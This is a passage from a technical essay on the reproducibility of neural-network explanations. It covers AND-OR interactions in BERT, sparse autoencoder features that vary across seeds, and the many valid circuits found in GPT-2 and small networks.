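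For one sentence, the 50 strongest interactions of each BERT model, counting AND and OR together, had 25 in common with the joint loss and 16 with the ordinary one. Two random lists of that length would share about one, so both results are far above chance. Surprisingly, the 32% overlap with the ordinary loss is higher than the 11% to 21% overlap between two runs on the same BERT model in the different-start test. That test used longer lists and many sentences, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if two different models can agree more than two runs on the same model do, the starting values probably account for much of the disagreement.

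The rise from 16 to 25 is weak evidence that the joint method finds better interactions, because the method's loss rewards agreement between the models' lists and Chen and colleagues judge the lists by that same agreement. A fairer test would extract interactions jointly from two models and check how many reappear in a third model explained separately. Researchers could also pair a model with one trained on random labels. If the overlap rose just as much, shared knowledge of the task would not explain the rise.

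More importantly for the disagreement between runs, Chen and colleagues applied the different-start test only to the ordinary sparsity loss. They didn't repeat it with the joint loss, so their results don't show whether the remedy cures the problem that motivated it. (Whether a shared interaction is also a true one is a separate question.)

### Reporting a range for each effect

A researcher can report how much each effect varies across tied explanations instead of choosing one. The linear programmes that find the lowest and highest value of each effect also work for near-ties, if the loss is allowed to exceed its minimum by a small margin, such as 5%. Including near-ties is useful for real networks, where a loss difference of a fraction of a percent is a poor reason to prefer one explanation.

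| Effect | Range for x_1 + x_2 | Range for exclusive or |
|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −0.025 to 1.025 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| AND of the pair | −0.025 to 1.025 | −1.05 to −0.95 |
| OR of the pair | −0.025 to 1.025 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

No interaction is necessary for x_1 + x_2, with or without the margin. For exclusive or, the pair's AND and OR effects are both necessary, and each word's own effect is close to zero in every good explanation.

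This approach assumes only that a low sparsity loss is the right criterion, and the starting values don't affect the result. Computing all the ranges takes more work than a single extraction, though, and the ranges can be uninformative. For x_1 + x_2, they show only that the model could be responding to the words or the pair. Separate ranges also hide how the effects depend on each other. In every exact list for x_1 + x_2, the first word's own effect and the pair's OR effect add up to 1, so at least one of them must be present. The researcher should therefore print one or two complete lists next to the ranges.

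Research on Rashomon sets applies the same idea to models. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that predict almost equally well on a dataset. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers can measure how much a feature's importance or an interaction's strength varies within the set.

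A Rashomon set contains different models that predict about equally well, whereas tied explanations all describe one model. Suppose "boring" and "disappointing" always occur together in a collection of reviews. A model that needs both words and a model that needs only one then predict equally well, so both belong to the Rashomon set. Masking one word distinguishes these models, but masking cannot distinguish tied AND-OR lists, because they agree on every masked sample. If a researcher measures AND-OR interactions across a Rashomon set, the results mix differences between models with differences between tied explanations, unless the extraction gives a unique answer for each model.

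### Practice in 2026

In their 2026 work on language models, Lou and colleagues still use the basic extraction procedure, which minimises the ordinary sparsity loss without the row maximum, even though two of them helped to develop the row maximum. The basic procedure is better for their purpose because they want to measure how similar language models are, and a loss that favours matching lists would inflate the measured similarity.

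The paper describes most of the procedure in detail but leaves out several settings that affect stability. It doesn't give the initial values of the γ parameters, the change in loss below which the algorithm stops, or the cut-off above which it keeps interactions. The experiments used 20 prompts from each of two text collections, and the paper reports no repeat runs from different starting points.

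Two models shared between 2 and 22 interactions for a given prediction, while 58 to 78 were not shared. The unshared interactions were weaker, involved more words and largely cancelled each other out. Lou and colleagues see them as noise-like patterns specific to one model. But if the runs started from random values, leftovers from unfinished optimisation would also tend to be weak, spread over large sets of words, a mix of positive and negative, and different in each run.

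*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* follows Li and Zhang's procedure for 50 open models. It rescales the absolute effects to run from 0 to 1 and keeps interactions above 0.1. The paper measures how stable the interactions are under small changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". For each interaction that is salient under at least one of the two prompts, the metric divides the change in the effect by the average of the effect's two absolute values. It then averages the results to give a score between 0 and 2.

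When changing the prompt altered a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. The extraction itself could cause some of this change. If one run returned the two separate effects for x_1 + x_2 and another returned the AND-plus-OR list, the metric would give the maximum score of 2 even though the prompt was the same. The baseline for judging any effect of the wording is therefore the score for two extractions from the same prompt with different initialisations.

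## Features learned by sparse autoencoders from different random seeds

Several groups have run the equivalent of the BERT experiment on sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds, which determine the starting values. In the largest case, two runs shared only 30% of their features.

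### Training a sparse autoencoder

When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. These features are directions in the space of activations, not sets of input variables. One of Paulo and Belrose's features is active on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". The autoencoder uses the same dictionary of features for every text, whereas an AND-OR list describes a single input.

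The encoder turns an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. The dictionary D turns the strengths back into an approximate activation:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=Dz+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. The standard loss adds a sparsity penalty to the squared reconstruction error:

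$$L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\sum_i |z_i|$$

The penalty is again a sum of absolute values (an L1 penalty), but of feature strengths instead of interaction effects. Autoencoders with this penalty usually use ReLU as σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, often over billions of tokens. Researchers usually keep every column of D at length 1, because otherwise doubling a column's length and halving its feature's strength would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

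### Why the loss can have separate minima

With a fixed dictionary, finding the best strengths under an L1 penalty is a lasso problem, which is convex. But training also learns the dictionary, and multiplying its entries by strengths that depend on the encoder makes the loss non-convex.

A small example proves that the loss isn't convex. Suppose every activation is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). One autoencoder has these two directions as its first and second features, and another has them in the opposite order. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. If we average their parameters, both features become (0.5, 0.5), each has a strength of 0.5, and the activation (1, 0) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is now 0.5 and the penalty is unchanged, so the loss is higher halfway between two equally good solutions, which can't happen with a convex loss.

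These two autoencoders differ only in the order of their features, which is harmless. Paulo and Belrose think non-convexity also explains why runs find different features, because it creates many local optima. Non-convexity makes separate minima possible, but it doesn't prove that any two particular runs reached them. As with AND-OR interactions, a run may have stopped before reaching a minimum.

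### Matching the features of two runs

The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers first have to match features across seeds. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest average similarity. They count a feature as shared if it has the same partner under encoder and dictionary directions, with both similarities at least 0.7.

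A simpler method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features have the same neighbour. Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods give almost the same share.

The threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. But chance matches are very unlikely, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by randomly rotating one dictionary, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. Chance matches therefore don't explain the overlap shares for autoencoders, though some of the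 BERT figures may be close to chance.

### From two seeds to nine

The 30% figure comes from autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward network inside Llama 3 8B. The share was 42% for autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

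Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the features in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore be much more likely to reappear than others.

The features without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its automatically written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active, yet the feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A second run may therefore not find the same feature, even when that feature has a clear explanation.

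On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more features in common than TopK ones. Consistent with this, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) had earlier reported similar features from two seeds with ReLU and an L1 penalty. The paper also describes autoencoders trained to preserve only the model's final output probabilities, without reconstructing the activation. Those runs learned very different features, even though they preserved the output about equally well. Training the autoencoders to reproduce the activations of later layers as well made the features similar again. AND-OR extraction resembles the less stable version because it also uses only the model's outputs.

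### Ninety-six seeds

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reproducible each feature is. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with k = 64 and 16,384 features. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Dividing this count by 95 gives the feature's estimated probability of reappearing.

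Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 (at least 91 matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (at most 4 matches). In this setting, they report 45% to 52% of features as stable and 8% to 10% as unstable, so around 40% fall between the two cut-offs. The average estimate was about 0.75, well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues compare only dictionary directions.

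Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compare their importance fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, so the unstable group was active about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing the unstable features still hardly changed the reconstruction, whereas removing a quarter as many stable ones made it much worse. The same was true of next-token prediction when they put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. The features that vary from seed to seed thus matter less to the model's behaviour than their number suggests.

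Unstable and stable features also differ in content. Among features with reasonably good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature activates on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one activates on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

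As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random parameters. Most of the stable features disappeared, although many of the remaining features still had high interpretability scores. The agreement between runs on the trained GPT-2 therefore reflects something the model learned, not just the autoencoder's design.

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference:

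| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

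A small example suggests one reason for the L1 version's stability. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. Then

$$(2,1)=2\,(1,0)+1\,(0,1)=1\,(1,0)+\sqrt2\,u$$

Both forms use two features and have no error, so a TopK rule with k = 2 doesn't favor either one. The L1 penalty favors the second, because its strengths add up to about 2.41, compared with 3 for the first. But the penalty also shrinks all the strengths, which makes the reconstruction worse.

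The example also shows that two runs can have the same dictionary and still describe an activation differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a general version of this. It defines an autoencoder as identifiable only if independent runs produce the same dictionary and the same strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features.

Longer training removes some of the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Unfinished training therefore explains some of the instability, at least in short runs. The plateau doesn't show whether the rest comes from separate minima or from ties.

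All three seed studies used the same data order in every run. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes features easier to match, so agreement between fully independent runs may be lower than these figures.

### Different features in the same subspace

When a feature does not reappear in a dictionary trained from a different seed, the new dictionary may not cover that part of the activation space, or it may cover it with different directions. An example with three perpendicular directions is enough to show the second case.

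| Run | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| B | (2, 2, −1)/3 | (2, −1, 2)/3 | (−1, 2, 2)/3 |

The highest similarity between any feature of A and any feature of B is 2/3, just below the threshold, so the runs share no features. But both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace, so combinations of either set (with negative strengths allowed) can produce every vector in it. Sparsity can still favour one set. If the activations usually lie along A's directions, representing an activation usually takes one feature from A but three from B.

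Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the GPT-2 dictionaries. They measured the effective rank of each group of features, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the features' directions spread. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. They also found that the main directions of one run's unstable features could reproduce another run's unstable features almost as well as that other run's own main directions could.

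An effective rank of 59% to 65% is still 450 to 500 dimensions, and any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 232 dimensions, so some of this agreement is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence that the region is specific to unstable features. They trained a simple classifier to recognise these features by their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on another run's dictionary as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7.

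To test the mechanism, they built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly from every seed. The features learned for the plane reappeared across seeds with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true ones poorly. The subspaces they spanned were still more alike across runs than random subspaces, which suggests that the autoencoders recovered some information about the plane but not its individual features.

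Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation, though. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four directions at right angles, which is close enough to count as a match. If the learned features had stayed in the plane and spread around it, nearly all of them would have matched. Many must have pointed partly out of the plane, bunched together or gone unused. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, rotation alone can easily prevent matches. Gerasimov and colleagues say the mechanism may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

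Two explanations can therefore differ in their individual items but agree on a coarser summary. For AND-OR lists, one such summary is the Shapley values, which depend only on the model's scores and so are the same for every exact list. For example, x_1 + x_2 can be explained by a separate effect for each word, or by an AND effect and an OR effect of the pair. Both explanations give each word a Shapley value of 1, and in the second, half comes from each interaction. But Shapley values omit the information about combinations that interactions were supposed to add. A shared subspace has the same limitation, since it doesn't show whether "words that begin with Tor" is one of the model's features.

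Stable features can be matched individually, without comparing subspaces instead. Lim and colleagues compared when matched features were active in autoencoders for Pythia-70m. At k = 64, about 64% of features matched in all three runs, and matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. For the second-closest direction, the correlation was at most 0.03, so the matches were not just directions that happened to be close together in a crowded region. At k = 256, only 3% of features were stable. More than two thirds of the features in that dictionary were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

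### Training methods that raise consistency

In 2024, Marks and colleagues trained two autoencoders in parallel and penalised differences between their features. This approach resembles Chen and colleagues' joint extraction from two models, and it takes twice as much compute as training one autoencoder.

Another approach is to restrict the dictionary. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, require features to be weighted averages of the training data. Their runs agreed well, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the agreement to a shared starting dictionary and to the choice of metric. Runs that start close together can finish close together even if training does not bring them closer. The paper recommends starting runs from different dictionaries and measuring the distance between them throughout training.

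*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the dot product of each feature's encoder direction and dictionary direction to equal 1, which adds no parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar and improved reconstruction. However, most of the runs used only 50 million tokens. Instability falls early in training even without this constraint, so part of the gain may come from faster convergence.

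Nelson and colleagues tested three changes on Pythia-160M, adding them one at a time. They measured the similarity of matched features and the Jaccard similarity of the sets of features active on the same input.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched features | Jaccard of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Strengths may be negative | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
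| Also a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also an encoder with several steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative strengths made both the dictionary and its use more consistent, but raised error by about 7%. The full version had the lowest error but was less consistent than plain TopK. It had been almost perfectly consistent on artificial data made from independent random directions, so consistency on artificial data doesn't guarantee consistency on a real model.

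In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) drop the encoder and run a separate optimisation to find the feature strengths for each activation. Across two vision and two language settings, this raised dictionary consistency by 17.6% and strength consistency by 35.9% over the average of six autoencoder types. The method takes more computation because every new activation needs an iterative search instead of one pass through an encoder.

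Choi and colleagues also tested whether consistency is a sign of correctness. In artificial data with known features, the correlation between agreement across seeds and recovery of the truth was 0.90 for the dictionary and 0.99 for the strengths. This supports using agreement as a rough guide to correctness, but a method can make the same mistake with every seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues combine features from several training runs without changing the training method. They remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 features with the highest probability of reappearing, and briefly train the resulting autoencoder on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its features were slightly easier to interpret, with an average score of 0.850 versus 0.818, but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing selected features affects only the intended concept.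 The main drawback is having to train several autoencoders to obtain one. Some of the selected features also drifted towards less reproducible directions during the final training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

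## Different circuits for the same behaviour

AND-OR extraction uses only a model's outputs, so examining the steps inside the network might resolve its ties. Researchers usually describe those steps using circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that they think produce a given behaviour. The idea developed in work on image models around 2020 and later spread to language models (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

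Even when looking inside a single network, researchers have found many different circuits for the same behaviour. This may be because the criteria for a good circuit allow several, because analysts choose different settings, or because the network is redundant, meaning that several of its parts can do the same job.

### Finding and testing a circuit

A language model's main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward blocks.

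A standard test task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A corrupted prompt removes the clue to the answer, for example by replacing the second "John" with a new name.

The basic experiment is activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. It takes three runs.

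1. Run the model on the original prompt and store each component's activation.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Repeat one of these runs, but replace one component's activation with its value from the other run, and measure how the output changes.

Putting a corrupted value into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting an original value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

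The ACDC algorithm applies this test to edges. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with its corrupted value. If the output barely changes, ACDC deletes the edge. Some faster methods estimate the effects of all edges from gradients, and others use optimisation to learn which edges to keep.

To test a finished circuit, researchers let only its edges carry the original signals and check whether the model still gives the right answer. They also disable the circuit and leave everything else intact. Many studies use a looser test that keeps every connection leaving a selected component, including connections the circuit-finding algorithm had deleted. Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

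When a network has redundant routes, the circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose a network has two routes from the prompt to the answer, and either one is enough. When ACDC blocks route 1, route 2 still produces the answer, so ACDC deletes route 1. When it then blocks route 2, the answer disappears, so it keeps route 2. If it tests route 2 first, it keeps route 1 instead. The two circuits have no edge in common, and both reproduce the model's answers.

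In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. This order is arbitrary because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The resulting circuits for indirect object identification had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one.

### Enumerating every explanation of a small network

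Explanations can also disagree because a search missed the best circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR) perfectly and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They explained the network in two ways. In the circuit-first approach, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept as circuits those that gave all the right answers. They then looked for readings of each circuit. A reading assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that fits the neuron's activations.

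The algorithm-first approach starts with a logical formula and searches for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Take the formula "at least one input is on, and not both". With both inputs off, its first part is false and the output is 0. Setting that part to true changes the output to 1. If a neuron carries this value, copying its activation from a run with one input on into the run with both off must also change the network's output from 0 to 1. An algorithm aligns perfectly with the network if every such exchange, for every pair of input settings, has the same result in the algorithm and the network.

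| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| The reading of a given circuit | 535.8 readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the two algorithms tested align perfectly |
| The neurons that carry a given algorithm | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms together |

The algorithm-first test is much stricter than anything in AND-OR extraction because it changes the network's internal values and checks the effects. Both algorithms still pass, each in several places.

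A second network, also trained on exclusive or, shows where some of the readings come from. In one of its circuits, a neuron's activation decreases with the number of inputs that are on. A logic gate has only two values, so reading the neuron as a gate requires choosing a threshold. With a threshold of −0.003 the neuron computes "not both", and with a threshold of 0.321 it computes "neither". The same ambiguity makes x_1 + x_2 hard to describe with AND and OR interactions, because no logic gate represents a count.

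Other differences are only in labelling. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on this second network and found four that aligned, with 12 placements in total. Two of the four, which amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which state of a neuron counts as true. The other two form a similar pair, so there are six distinct placements if we ignore labels. These six still include a choice between neurons, because two neurons in the first layer can each carry the value "at least one input is on".

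When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had only one circuit with only one reading, and fewer than 2% had a single placement.

It is unclear what this implies for language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so language models might have fewer explanations because they learn a huge number of tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

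### How much the analyst's settings matter

In a single-author preprint, Mahale asks what happens when two competent analysts study the same model with the same software but choose different reasonable settings. Mahale studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varies settings including the discovery method, what replaces a blocked signal, how the prompt is corrupted, how a circuit is scored and how strict the threshold is. Every option comes from published software.

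Mahale preregistered a plan covering 18,480 combinations of settings. One discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed rule turned into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The statement gives the part of the network that contains most of the circuit and the circuit's approximate size.

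Two circuits shared a median of 4% of their combined edges (their Jaccard similarity). The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour occurs in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it occurs in late layers.

Most of this disagreement involves differences in circuit size. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about a third have only 10. Going by the published counts, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other in 47% of pairs. The similarity of such a pair can't exceed 4%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The median similarity is therefore poor evidence that the circuits use different parts of the model.

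Mahale also compares circuits of equal size and finds that the statements differ in 27.5% of pairs. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure is 42.3%, so the discovered circuits contain information about the model. The advantage comes from circuits with up to 200 edges. At 500 to 2,000 edges, the statements about random circuits are more stable, but only because a random set of 1,000 edges touches practically every component and so always leads to the same statement.

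No single setting explains the disagreement. Fixing the scoring metric reduces it most, but 59.4% of pairs still have different statements. Fixing the random seed lowers the rate by only 0.09 percentage points. However, the seed in this study selects the prompts, whereas for BERT and sparse autoencoders it set the starting values of an optimisation. This result therefore has no bearing on the disagreement between runs with different starting values.

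Makou and colleagues offer a more reassuring interpretation of different-looking circuits. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, all for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Some circuits came from sequences of common words and others from sequences of rarer ones. The average similarity between two circuits extracted from the same group of words ranged from 0.39 to 0.79 across the models.

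The differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Edges found only in one group's circuits improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

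Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable, because they succeed on different prompts. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the least accurate group of circuits was right on 51% of prompts, about the same as guessing between two names, and little agreement is expected at that accuracy. The most accurate group was right on 95%, and for those circuits a low kappa mainly means that their few mistakes fell on different prompts. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that nearly all worked well and came from one set of settings, so both studies can be right.

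Weak circuits also complicate the results of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), which used gradient-based methods to extract circuits from three language models. Resampling the prompts gave circuits with an average similarity of 0.56, and changing the settings could lower it much further. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of the method produced circuits of 9 and 6 edges that shared only one edge. But each circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained the model's behaviour well.

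Some settings change what is being tested as well as the result. In the preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

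This happens because these neurons have nearly the same activation for every question. The model relies on this constant signal, which doesn't appear to contain information about Paris or Stockholm. Even with correct measurements, an analyst who replaces the activations with zeros would include the neurons in a circuit, while one who replaces them with values from other questions would leave them out.

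### Redundancy inside the network

Yavuz went on to test redundancy directly, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Its researchers removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Such an experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

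Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The correct answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tested every subset of the 12 neurons, since there are only 4,096.

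| Model | Questions studied | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, flipped by each of two disjoint subsets | Smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small margin between the two answers, but for only 4 of the 13 with a large one. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the dividing line between small and large margins was chosen after looking at the data. Yavuz also determined the disjoint subsets' flips from the scores of the two answers, without having the model write out its answers to confirm them.

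The link with confidence could arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 4, any five neurons flip the answer, so two such subsets can be disjoint. If the margin is 8 and the neurons' effects are the same, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two subsets of nine share at least six.

But additive effects don't explain every case. If effects added up, two disjoint flipping subsets would give the whole group an effect of more than twice the margin. The median group effect was about 1.9 times the margin in Llama and 1.8 times in Gemma, yet more than half of the questions had disjoint flipping subsets. For some of these questions, the subsets must partly duplicate each other's effect, unless other neurons in the group reduced the group's effect.

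Larger circuits show a similar pattern. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes searching for a second GPT-2 circuit while penalising the reuse of edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each solved indirect object identification perfectly when all edges outside it were set to zero. They shared 96 edges, which the paper calls close to chance, but random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

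Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different starting values produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.95% and only 20 edges common to all of them. Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 circuits is a very strict test of agreement. Altogether the circuits used 6,560 different edges, each appearing in three circuits on average. Random circuits of the same size would have used about 15,000.

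The paper also identifies a chain of three edges that gets 86.7% of the answers right by itself. The full model can make up for the loss of any one of these edges, keeping its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers its accuracy to about 31%.

Earlier research found backup heads in GPT-2, which take over when an experimenter disables the main ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its circuits differ from these backups because they are already active in normal operation. The evidence for this is limited, since the tests ran each circuit with the rest of the model switched off.

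### Telling the causes apart

Redundancy inside the network can't cause the ties between AND-OR explanations, because two networks with the same scores on the masked samples have the same ties, even if they work differently inside.

Several causes can combine to produce different circuits. In the two-route example, the network is redundant, the criterion accepts either route, and the search order decides which one appears in the result. Holding the settings fixed and checking every candidate, as Méloux and colleagues did, isolates the analyst's part, because any disagreement that remains comes from the criterion or the network. When checking every candidate is impossible, more data can help. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* notes that noise from a limited sample of prompts shrinks as the sample grows, whereas a true lack of identifiability remains even with unlimited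 data.

A stricter criterion should reduce the number of acceptable circuits, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* provides evidence of this. It ran a method that learns which edges to keep, using different random seeds. When the circuits only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair had a Jaccard similarity of 6%. The lowest similarity rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. These stricter circuits were larger, with about 500 edges instead of 320, but random circuits of either size would have a similarity below 1%.

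Two different circuits can both work even if the network has only one mechanism. Suppose four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer if the total exceeds 4.5. The edges worth 1 and 4 are enough, and so are the edges worth 2 and 3, but the model adds up all four. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves a general version of this, assuming that edge effects roughly add up. The number of possible subsets of edges grows so quickly with the size of the model that some very different subsets must have nearly equal totals.

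A better test of redundancy is to disable one circuit and see whether the other still works. In GPT-2, disabling the 1,158-edge circuit leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so the two circuits are not independent backups. Either both circuits need the 96 edges they share, or the remaining edges of the model interfere with what is left of the other circuit.

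Redundancy need not lead to several explanations if the criterion requires a circuit to include every route. In the two-route example, either route alone reproduces the answer, but disabling one leaves the other working. If a circuit must reproduce the answer and removing it must also stop the model from producing that answer, only the circuit with both routes qualifies. However, the two GPT-2 circuits passed both tests, so more than one circuit can meet even this stricter criterion in a real model.

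## Can one extracted explanation be called the model's reasoning?

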